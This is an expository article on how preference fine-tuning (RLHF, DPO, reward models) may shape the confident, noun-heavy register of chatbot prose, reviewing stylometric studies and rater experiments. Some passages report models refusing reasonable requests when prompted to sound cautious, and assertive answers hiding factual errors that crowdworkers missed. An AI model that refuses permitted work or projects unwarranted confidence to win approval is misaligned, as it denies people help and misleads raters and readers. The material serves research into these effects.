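# Preference-based fine-tuning and the authoritative style of language model outputs

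## How preference training works and what register means

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can produce fluent text, to improve qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, tact or clarity. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

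The training also affects how answers sound. Chatbots often write in a confident, formal, orderly way, like an expert explaining something to a layperson. One proposed explanation is that the people who compare answers prefer text that sounds authoritative, even when it is no more accurate, and that training amplifies this preference. Testing this explanation requires knowing how raters' choices change a model's writing and what makes text sound authoritative.

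### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text from a very large body of writing, so it continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

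Developers turn a base model into an assistant in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example answers written by people or by other models. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but every text is now a request followed by a reply. It learns that format and, presumably, much of the style of whoever wrote the replies.

Next, developers collect preferences. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, picks the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers and is meant to predict which ones raters would prefer. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well. By Lambert's account, training InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this process, took surprisingly little data: about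 10,000 example answers, comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the last stage.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers of production systems rarely go through the stages only once and keep revising the preference data and reward models. Many also add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards results a program can check, such as a correct answer or code that passes its tests. Here, "tuned model" means the end product, a base model that has gone through SFT and, usually, preference-based fine-tuning. Comparing a base model with a tuned model therefore measures the combined effect of all the training in between, and cannot by itself isolate the effect of the preferences.

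Some developers release the intermediate versions, which allows a narrower comparison. Lambert prints two answers from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to a question about what RLHF is, one after SFT only and the other after preference training. The SFT answer is four paragraphs of plain prose. The later answer has similar information but is longer and divided into numbered points with bold labels. A single pair of answers is weak evidence of a general pattern.

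### What the reward model measures

Raters give choices and the training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer to a prompt has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

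If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) explains how little the fit determines. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward for a given prompt changes no predicted choice, so the score has no absolute meaning. The choices also don't include the rater's reasons. Zhao imagines a rater comparing two answers to a medical question. One is cautious and mentions uncertainty, while the other is shorter and leaves out a critical caveat. If the rater picks the cautious one, nobody can tell from that label alone how much the rater valued caution,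 how much they would have valued brevity, or how they would compare two longer answers.

Preference training can reward style as well as substance, because most pairs of answers differ in both. If the winning answers tend to sound slightly more confident than the losing ones across thousands of pairs, the reward model fits the data better when it scores confident wording higher in its own right. This is true whether raters liked the confidence itself or the better-informed answers merely tended to have it.

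### How a slight preference becomes a large change

The last stage of RLHF does not simply maximize the reward. A reward model is reliable only for text resembling what raters compared, and a language model under unlimited pressure to score well would soon wander off into odd text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced:

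maximize: average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of (new probability ÷ starting probability). The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to where it began, even when moving further away would increase its reward.

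This problem has an exact solution, which both Lambert and Zhao derive. For each prompt,

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r/β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the distribution on the right the target. A little algebra turns the objective into β × log Z minus β times the divergence between the new model and the target. The first term does not depend on the new model at all. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best the model can do is match the target.

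Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this operation exponential tilting and compares β to the scale parameter in economists' logit models of choice. As β shrinks, the output concentrates on the answers with the highest scores. The exponential matters for style because it can amplify a slight preference among raters. Suppose a model can phrase the same content in a confident or a plain way, and starts out confident in 10% of its answers. Suppose raters, shown both versions, choose the confident one 55% of the time, and the reward model captures this preference exactly. The raters' odds of choosing the confident version are then 55 to 45, or about 1.22. The formula multiplies the model's odds of writing confidently by 1.22 raised to the power 1/β. The confident share rises from 10% to 12% when β is 1, to 45% when β is 0.1, and to 86% when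 β is 0.05.

(The numbers are made up, and β means something only relative to the size of the rewards.)

If only 55% of raters prefer a style, training can still produce a model that uses it almost always, so the 45% who chose the plain version see very little of it. The consistency of a preference also matters more than its strength. A particular fact improves the answer to one question, but a confident tone can be used in nearly every answer, so even a small preference for that tone pushes the model in the same direction throughout training.

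Whether the tilt helps or harms depends on the reward. Gans proves that the tilt raises output quality when the reward equals true quality, and shows that it can amplify the error when the reward is wrong. If the reward tracks quality fairly well but also credits a surface feature, the tilt would presumably do some of both.

Developers can only approximate the formula's solution, because nobody can list every possible answer. Instead, the model samples answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes many small updates. The result may stop well short of the target. The tilt also multiplies starting probabilities, so a style that the SFT model almost never produces needs a very large reward to become common.

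Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate reward model. Its inventors read the solution backwards. If the tuned model is the tilted version of the starting model, then its probabilities reveal the reward:

r = β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability) + β × log Z

When this expression for the reward is substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, the Z terms cancel because both answers belong to the same prompt. The resulting formula predicts raters' choices using only the two models' probabilities, and developers can fit it directly to the preference pairs. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The reward is still present implicitly, so style can still influence it.

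Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, but lowers the rejected one further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to text that resembles neither. If they are right, a model could acquire habits that no rater ever saw.

### Who supplies the preferences

"Human feedback" often comes from paid raters. Companies buy comparisons from specialist vendors, who organize the raters and give them long written instructions. Lambert puts the price at a dollar or more per comparison, sometimes above ten dollars. Raters commonly mark their preference on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce it to a winner and a loser, which discards how strongly the rater felt. Lambert lists whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own taste as an open question.

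Ordinary users supply preferences too. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and asked which they liked better, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Whether a click is used for training or only for evaluation depends on the product.

Language models known as LLM judges now do much of the judging in place of human raters, at a cost that Lambert puts below one cent per judgement. Most of the popular public datasets for DPO now come from such judges, although leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model preferences are consistent and biased. GPT-4, for instance, tended to favour longer answers and answers that resembled its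 own, and exponential tilting magnifies consistent biases of this kind.

Developers build some preference pairs without a judge by taking a strong model's answer as the winner and a weak model's as the loser. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) uses this method, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained with it.

A "preference" in the training data may record a nurse's considered opinion, a bored user's click, another model's tendencies, or which of two models was larger. An explanation of style that starts from human taste therefore applies to only some of the data.

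### Register and credibility cues

Linguists use the term "register" for the variety of language that suits a situation, such as academic prose, a news report or casual talk. The term allows a more precise description of chatbot prose than "formal" or "academic". *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) summarizes the account associated with the linguist Douglas Biber, which describes a register by the situation in which people use it, the linguistic features that are frequent in it, and the function that connects the features to the situation. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and contractions because the speakers are face to face and have no time to plan. Academic writers pack information into long noun phrases because they have time to edit and their readers want the detail. Researchers can count such features, and Biber's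 own method places texts along six dimensions of features that occur together.

Register differs from personal style, which is the set of language habits that marks one author or a group of authors. A chemist who writes a journal article and then a message to a friend changes register, but may use a few favourite phrases in both. The distinction is not sharp, and Yang and Carpuat cite the linguist Jack Grieve's argument that authors differ from one another largely because they "write in subtly different registers". It is still useful for language models. Unusually frequent use of one particular word looks like personal style, while a general shift towards dense, impersonal, noun-heavy sentences is a shift of register.

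The functional part of the definition suggests a rival explanation for the authoritative style. Assistants mostly explain things in writing to strangers who asked for information, and expository prose suits that situation. A tuned model might therefore write like an encyclopedia because its example answers were explanations, even if no one preferred answers that sounded authoritative.

A credibility cue is a narrower thing: a surface feature that makes a text seem more trustworthy or expert whether or not it is correct. The candidates that researchers have examined include

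- a confident tone, with few hedges (words or phrases that mark uncertainty, such as "perhaps" or "I think");
- citations and references;
- learned or elevated vocabulary;
- visible structure, such as headings and numbered lists;
- length;
- an impersonal tone.

None of these cues is a fault in itself. A citation can lead to real evidence, an expert who is sure of something ought to sound sure, and a long answer may contain more. Lambert suggests that longer answers can also feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. A cue becomes a problem when it leads people to give an answer more credit than its content deserves, which can happen because the cue is usually easier to produce than the content.

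### The four links

The claim that preference training gives models an authoritative style, and that the style makes people believe them more, is really a chain of four claims:

1. The rater link: raters favour a credibility cue apart from the content that comes with it.
2. The reward link: the reward, whether a separate model or the implicit reward of DPO, gives the cue credit.
3. The optimization link: training against that reward increases the cue in the model's output.
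4. The reader link: people who read the output find it more credible because of the cue.

Each link in the chain needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail. Raters may choose longer answers because they contain more useful information, so a test of the rater link has to hold the content fixed or adjust for it. A reward model may fail to learn a preference that raters have, or it may reward a cue that human raters never cared about, especially when an LLM judge supplied the labels. A tuned model can be more formal than its base model solely because of the example answers used in SFT, so the optimization link can only be tested by comparing the model just before and just after preference training, or by an experiment that changes the reward. Readers may like a tidy answer better without believing it any more than an untidy one.

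Raters could also favour confident prose, and readers could trust it, while models write that way for reasons unrelated to preferences. The remedy would then be to change the example answers, and changing how raters judge would do little. Because some links could hold without others, each section below states which of the four its evidence tests.

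## How the register of tuned models differs from that of base models

If preference training gives language models an authoritative style, a tuned model should write differently from its base model. Comparing the two is a rough first test of the optimization link, because if they wrote the same way, there would be no change in style for preferences to explain.

### Biber's six dimensions

Most researchers who make this comparison use a method that Biber published in 1988. He counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in texts from 23 registers, then used a statistical technique called factor analysis to group features that tend to occur together. Texts with many contractions, for example, also tend to have many second-person pronouns and relatively few nouns. The analysis gave six main groupings, called dimensions. Each feature has a loading on a dimension, a number between −1 and 1 that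 shows how closely the feature follows that dimension. On the first dimension, contractions have a loading of 0.90 and nouns have a loading of −0.80. Researchers score a text by combining its feature counts according to the loadings.

| Dimension | Contrast | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved or informational | Involved: "I", "you", contractions, verbs such as "think". Informational: nouns, long words, prepositions |
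| 2 | Narrative or non-narrative | Narrative: past tense, third-person pronouns |
| 3 | Explicit or situation-dependent reference | Explicit: relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalizations. Situation-dependent: adverbs such as "here" and "now" |
| 4 | Overt persuasion or neutral exposition | Persuasive: infinitives, "will", "should", conditional clauses |
| 5 | Abstract or non-abstract | Abstract: passives, linking words such as "therefore" |
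| 6 | On-line elaboration or integrated information | Elaborated: "that" clauses after verbs, demonstratives such as "this" |

Biber named the dimensions after what the features in each group usually do in a text. "Informational" here means rich in nouns, prepositions and long words. An informational text does not necessarily contain more information, or more accurate information, than a chatty one.

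### Continuing a human text

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied these dimensions to 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from BE21, a corpus of contemporary British English that ranges from press reports to romance fiction, and compared the model's continuation of each text with the human author's. A model that picked up the author's register from the opening would score about the same as the author on all six dimensions.

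Some dimensions vary a good deal even within one person's text. On the first dimension, the second parts of the human texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first parts. To compare shifts across dimensions, Milička and colleagues divided each model's average difference from the human continuations by a measure of this natural variation:

normalized shift = average of (human continuation − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (second human part − first human part)

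The results are easy to misread because a standard error shrinks as a corpus grows. In a corpus of 500 texts, it is about 1/22 of the standard deviation, so a normalized shift of 22 would mean that the model's average departure equalled one standard deviation of the differences normally found between two parts of a human text.

Most models moved the texts in the same directions: towards informational prose on the first dimension, towards explicit reference on the third, and away from abstract style on the fifth. The move towards explicit reference was the most consistent and often very large. Narrative style and on-line elaboration changed little. (Milička and colleagues list explicit reference as the negative end of the third dimension, whereas Biber's loadings put it at the positive end, so the direction deserves some caution. The counts of single features described below agree with the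 direction they report.)

This combination is only partly academic. Academic writers use many nouns and refer to things explicitly, but they also use many passives and words like "therefore", and tuned models shift away from those on the fifth dimension.

Base models generally stayed closer to the human texts. Llama 3.1 405B Base had the smallest overall shift in English, about as large as the difference between two parts of a human text. OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, did very well on explicit reference, where most other models failed, although it shifted significantly on the first, second and fourth dimensions. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of these clustered at about −30 on the first dimension, far towards the informational end, and about 7.5 on the fourth.

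Some of the failures are overwritten rather than authoritative. One of the texts was a memoir about the meaning of hope. A Llama model continued it in much the same reflective voice, while GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and called it "brave, grounding, life-giving".

GPT-3.5 Turbo complicates the contrast between base and tuned models. Milička and colleagues ran it both as a chat assistant and in a completion mode that continues a text. On the first two dimensions, the two modes differed mainly in fiction and scored about the same in press and learned texts. Although the model had been through RLHF, in completion mode it matched the human texts very well with ordinary random sampling, but came second to last when it always chose the most probable next word. At least in this model, preference training had not destroyed the ability to write in other registers.

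The fourth dimension, overt persuasion, sounds from its name like the most relevant to authority. Texts score high on it when their writers openly argue for a course of action. Milička and colleagues report no common direction for it across models, and even the human texts' scores changed considerably between their first and second parts. Their results therefore give no reason to think that tuning generally makes models argue more openly.

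The models did worse in Czech, for which linguists have identified eight dimensions. The best had an overall shift of about 40, which even the worst models barely exceeded in English. Most wrote more cohesively and more generally than the human authors, stated more facts and fewer attitudes, and addressed the reader less. This resembles an authoritative manner more than the English results do. But no true base model produced usable Czech, so there is no evidence that tuning caused it.

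### Participial clauses and nominalizations

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used a similar design but looked at each feature separately. They started with 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic articles, blogs, podcasts and film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the author's next 500 words. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

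The tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility" in a sentence about a wrestler, at 2 to 5 times the human rate. They used nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The figures for GPT-4o were 5.3 and 2.1. GPT-4o also joined phrases with "and" or "or" 1.9 times as often as people did, and used passives that name no agent about half as often. The base Llama models stayed much closer to human rates on these features. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models showed largely the same patterns as the 8-billion-parameter ones.

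These counts fit the shifts that Milička and colleagues describe. In Biber's scheme, nominalizations and joined phrases count towards explicit reference, and passives count towards abstract style. Participial clauses fit less neatly, because Reinhart and colleagues treat them as a mark of dense, noun-heavy prose, while in Biber's analysis they are associated with narrative. More participial clauses would raise a text's narrative score and fewer past-tense verbs would lower it, so a model's output could change in both ways and still get an ordinary score.

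In the notes *llm style*, Reinhart describes the result as a denser and "more academic style", even in continuations of fiction and TV scripts. The counts show that the style is denser, but calling it academic is an interpretation, and the shortage of passives is one reason to be cautious about it.

### Choosing a register without a sample

Asking a model to continue a text shows it which register to use. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) instead gave seven tuned open models only a description of the situation. The prompt for a conversation described the speakers and their topics, and the prompt for the introduction to a research paper supplied the title and abstract. The other registers were how-to articles, news reports and short stories.

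Nieth and colleagues counted Biber's 67 features in 600 texts per model and register, then measured how far each collection was from a human one:

distance = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

The distance between two collections of texts is zero when their features have the same distribution. Two samples of human texts were rarely more than about 0.0025 apart. Every model's texts were farther than that from human texts in every register, and adding up to three human examples to the prompt did not bring any model within that distance.

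Conversation was especially difficult for the models, and all seven wrote dialogue that was less involved than real conversation. In every register, with a few exceptions in fiction, the models used longer words and more nominalizations, participial clauses and attributive adjectives than people did. In introductions to research papers, though, they used fewer ordinary nouns than people did, and all but one tended to be more narrative, so the models were evidently not writing everything in the style of a research paper. Human how-to articles and stories tended to score higher on overt persuasion than the models' versions.

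The experiment included no base models because they tend not to follow instructions. Every prompt also required the model to begin with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which may have made the responses sound more like an assistant's. But Nieth and colleagues tried four rewordings of the prompt for conversations, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

A similar shift appears when models work on essays. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with models had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns, and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote on their own. Even when asked to make minimal edits, the models removed 31–56% of the pronouns. People who edited essays usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

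### Compressed prose in newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3 are no longer recent. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, among them Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They looked for features that earlier psycholinguistic research had linked to difficulty in reading:

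- relative clauses without "that", as in "the job you hate";
- nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar it";
- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail";
- stacks of three or more nouns;
- long distances between grammatically connected words;
- rare word pairs and sequences.

They compared the models' output with human writing of roughly the same kind, such as chat with film subtitles and essays with school students' essays. They also translated each sentence of model output into Japanese and back to get a paraphrase with about the same content. If a construction became rarer in the paraphrase, the model had used it where a plainer wording was available.

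All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects with animate verbs than the human writers. Most also used rare sequences, nouns as verbs and relative clauses without "that" more often than the paraphrases did. Machine translation favours common phrasing, so a distinctive human writer might also look unusual beside the paraphrases, and human writers differ too, since a professional journalist would probably use more rare word pairs than a twelve-year-old. But both versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the base version of Olmo 3 7B used rare word sequences only slightly more often than the paraphrases, or no more often. In the Olmo family, the excess was larger in the tuned Instruct model than in the base model, and larger still in Think, a version trained for long reasoning.

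This style differs from the one in the earlier studies, although both use many nouns. "Calendar it" is not formal English, and in Biber's scheme leaving out "that" after a verb such as "think" counts as conversational. Clark and colleagues suggest that these constructions all save words. RLVR rewards a model for a correct answer whether or not a person could follow the wording, and a limited context window makes shorter wording useful. They doubt that the style comes from human feedback, because earlier research found that such feedback rewards longer answers.

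To see whether pressure for brevity can change grammar, they trained a small tuned model, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. The model earned a reward for a correct sentence and lost λ for each token, which is a word or part of a word. "Knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong" were equally correct. The exponential tilting described earlier predicts what should happen. If the shorter version saves Δ tokens, then at the optimum

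log odds of the short version = starting log odds + λΔ/β

When β is 0.04 and the short version saves one token, a penalty of 0.01 per token would raise the probability of choosing the short version from 50% to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 would raise it to 92%. When Clark and colleagues set β to zero, so that nothing kept the model near its starting point, it omitted "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on, at every penalty they tried. Human speakers include or omit "that" depending on the context.

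The change also extended to phrases the model had not been trained on, such as "so that" and "sure that". Of four unrelated grammatical constructions, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only when β was zero.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce compressed grammar in a small model. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because Clark and colleagues could not follow those through training, but it plausibly explains one change in the style of tuned models without appealing to raters' taste. The change is not permanent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features, and clearly lower in eight.

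### "Not X but Y"

Some habits of chatbot prose are closer to public speaking than to reference works. One is to deny something and replace it with something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) identifies this as epanorthosis, the classical figure of self-correction. The Roman rhetorician Quintilian observed that such corrections make a speech seem unprepared and the speaker therefore less calculating to a judge, so the figure would have been a credibility cue, at least in a Roman court.

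Boggia counted phrases such as "not X but Y" in texts by three sizes of Claude and by people. In oratory, the models used 33.5 per 10,000 words and the human speakers 14.9. In informal answers to questions, the models used 1.3 and people 8.2. Models and people did not differ significantly in journalism, encyclopedic prose or argumentative essays. The models also used such phrases often outside speeches, at 22.0 per 10,000 words in argumentative essays and 26.4 in promotional text, though Boggia had no human promotional texts for comparison.

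The evidence is weak. Boggia had about 20 short passages of model text for most genres and tested seven genres at once, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The human orators included Lincoln and Jefferson, so part of the gap may reflect the period in which they spoke.

Boggia's counts are also unreliable because the software searches for word patterns, and "not" followed by "but" often has nothing to do with self-correction. When two people checked an Italian version of the software, 82% of its matches in model text were genuine, compared with 17% in human text. If the English version were equally unreliable, the rates of genuine matches would be about 27 for models and 2.5 for people in oratory, and about 1.1 for models and 1.4 for people in informal answers. The models' excess in oratory would then be much larger than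 in the raw counts, and their shortage in informal answers would nearly disappear. These estimates ignore cases that the software missed. A similar check in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) also found that accuracy depends on the source, with 65% of matches for "not X but Y" genuine in one collection of research papers and 95% in another.

Boggia attributes the habit mainly to RLHF, arguing that raters like answers that sound confident. But this remains a conjecture, because the study includes no base model and the argument relies partly on research about overused single words.

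### From informational to authoritative

None of these researchers asked readers whether they found a text more credible, so their work does not show whether readers see "informational" text as "authoritative". They did not examine raters' choices or reward models either.

Biber's first dimension is also a poor measure of confidence. Texts at its informational end have few hedges, phrases like "I think" or words like "might", which probably makes them sound surer. But they also have few emphatic words, such as "really" and "completely", which writers use to insist on a point. A text that moves towards this end may therefore express both less doubt and less insistence, and the score does not separate the two. Counts of individual words also give mixed results. Reinhart and colleagues found that the GPT-4o models used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did,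 while all the Llama models, including the base versions, used them less often.

A low score for overt persuasion does not rule out an authoritative manner, because a text can persuade without openly urging anything, as encyclopedias do. The closest evidence these studies offer on readers' opinions is earlier research, cited by Reinhart and colleagues, that links similar features to human judgements of linguistic mastery, but a reader who admires the writing may still doubt what it claims.

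Difficult prose could make a text seem more or less authoritative, since some readers may take a long string of nouns as a sign of expertise and others as a sign of confused writing. Clark and colleagues did not test any readers, even for comprehension.

The shift also appears in dialogue and fiction, where sounding like an expert is rarely an advantage. Models write dialogue that is less like talk, and they use more nominalizations in most of the fiction that researchers have tested. If raters' taste for authority caused this, its effect must have spread from answers to stories and conversations. That is possible, since training often affects more than the cases it covers. But the rival explanation from the previous section fits at least as well: the model learned to write explanations from its example answers and uses that register by default elsewhere.

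### Why the comparison cannot isolate preference training

The difference between a tuned model and its base model has at least two parts:

tuned − base = (after SFT − base) + (tuned − after SFT)

Milička, Reinhart and their colleagues could observe only the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. If a tuned model uses twice as many nominalizations as its base model, SFT may have doubled them and preference training done nothing, or the other way round. SFT may also have tripled them, with preference training then removing a third. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that either raters' preferences or the tasks used in tuning could explain the differences between GPT-4o and the tuned Llama models, but say that developers have not published enough to tell which.

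Comparing tuned models with one another does not solve the problem. All seven in the experiment by Nieth and colleagues had both SFT and further preference-based training. One of them, Apertus 70B, was closer to human writing than Llama 3.3 70B in four of the five registers. Nieth and colleagues point out that its developers used about 4 million examples for instruction tuning, compared with more than 10 million for Llama. But the two models also differ in their preference method and base model training, so the number of examples is only one possible explanation.

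Preferences can also enter through SFT. If the example answers come from an assistant that has already had preference training, the new model can copy the resulting style before it has any preference training of its own. Base models can pick up the style too, because their training text may include the output of earlier assistants. Milička and colleagues valued davinci-002 because it is a base model from before such text became common.

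Milička and colleagues also found that models trained on preferences from different sources ended up with similar styles. Anthropic trained Claude partly on feedback from an AI, yet the Claude models were mixed in with GPT and Gemini models when the researchers grouped them by style. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the style comes from the taste of particular human raters, because the AI may have learned that taste from people.

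The prompts also differed. Base models received only the text, while tuned models were also told to continue it in the same style, because otherwise they tended to answer or summarize it. Prompts can greatly change a model's style without further training. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short instruction.

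A small experiment by Boggia shows why SFT is a serious candidate. To remove "not X but Y" from a model's Italian, Boggia first used DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers. The model learned to rank the pairs correctly, but on new prompts its use of the construction rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Boggia then used SFT on the plain answers from 797 pairs, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7. SFT had more data, so the comparison between the methods is not a fair one, and DPO might do much better with far more preference pairs. Still, SFT on fewer than a thousand answers removed the construction almost entirely, without any preference training.

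## Confident tone and judgements of accuracy

Researchers can test whether a confident tone makes answers more credible by asking people to judge the accuracy of answers that differ in how sure they sound. If raters overlook mistakes in confident-sounding answers, they will favour those answers.

### Missed errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied what raters' overall scores for an answer measure. They asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Other crowdworkers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

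Raters also had trouble separating the kinds of error. Some of the answers they saw came from a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less factually accurate. Raters were supposed to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked more factual errors in these answers. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence their other judgements.

In the main experiment, five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Hosking and colleagues added instructions to the prompts that raters could not see. One told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for long words and technical terms. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 outputs, a second scored overall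 quality, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each output was. The researchers then checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true rates. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of outputs in which each side found a factual error:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
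| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in assertive answers and the fewest in cautious ones, while crowdworkers found the reverse. Crowdworkers reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the request. Complex language had no such effect on crowdworkers. They found about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

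The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per instruction, so their error rates of 12.5% and 24.6% represent roughly 6 and 14 outputs. Chance could explain much of that difference, but it is unlikely to explain why crowdworkers reported errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers when the researchers found them in 24.6%. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up but had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs, which at the median pay of over £13 an hour allows less than three minutes. Trained raters with more time might miss fewer errors.

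Overall quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complexity (0.53). Assertive answers scored only slightly higher than ordinary ones, while cautious answers scored lower by a larger margin.

### Separating tone from content

The hidden instructions also changed the content of the outputs. In the cautious condition, refusals of reasonable requests rose from 3.5% to 24% of outputs. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates above, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. Some were also worse. For example, when one model was told to sound uncertain and asked how to make sloe gin, it wrote that it did not know much about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater would be right to give that answer a low score.

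The correlation of 0.68 also does not show which quality influenced the other. The third group of crowdworkers rated assertiveness under the heading "Persuasiveness", with a question about how assertive and persuasive each response was. A good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one, so raters may have called answers assertive because they were good.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test with 800 people, keeping the content the same and changing only the wording. Each person saw a picture, a description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers swapped individual words to make the reasoning hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely",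 "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

People reported the flaw in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. This supports the rater link, since raters' work includes looking for mistakes, but the effect is far smaller than in the earlier experiment. Differences in content probably caused some of the earlier effect. People may also have noticed the flaw just as often in confident reasoning but hesitated to contradict it.

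Tone had no detectable effect on whether people agreed with the verdict or would trust the system to make similar ones. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.56 for hedged reasoning and 2.70 for both neutral and confident reasoning. People who missed a flaw reported more agreement and trust than those who found it, but this does not show that missing the flaw caused the difference, because people who already agreed may have read less carefully. Moral questions are also a special case, because readers already have opinions about them and cannot look up the answer.

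### How readers take an unhedged answer

Hedges affect readers much more on questions of fact. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied expressions of certainty in models' answers, their effect on readers' decisions, and their origins in the training data. They distinguish strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's", from weakeners, or hedges, such as "perhaps it's". A plain statement, such as "The answer is (A)", has neither.

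In a 2023 test, nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models answered 284 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking for expressions of certainty raised it to 65%. Even then, six of the nine models used strengtheners, such as "I'm confident", significantly more often than hedges. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and those with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The markers therefore carried some information about accuracy, but answers with strengtheners were still wrong almost half the time.

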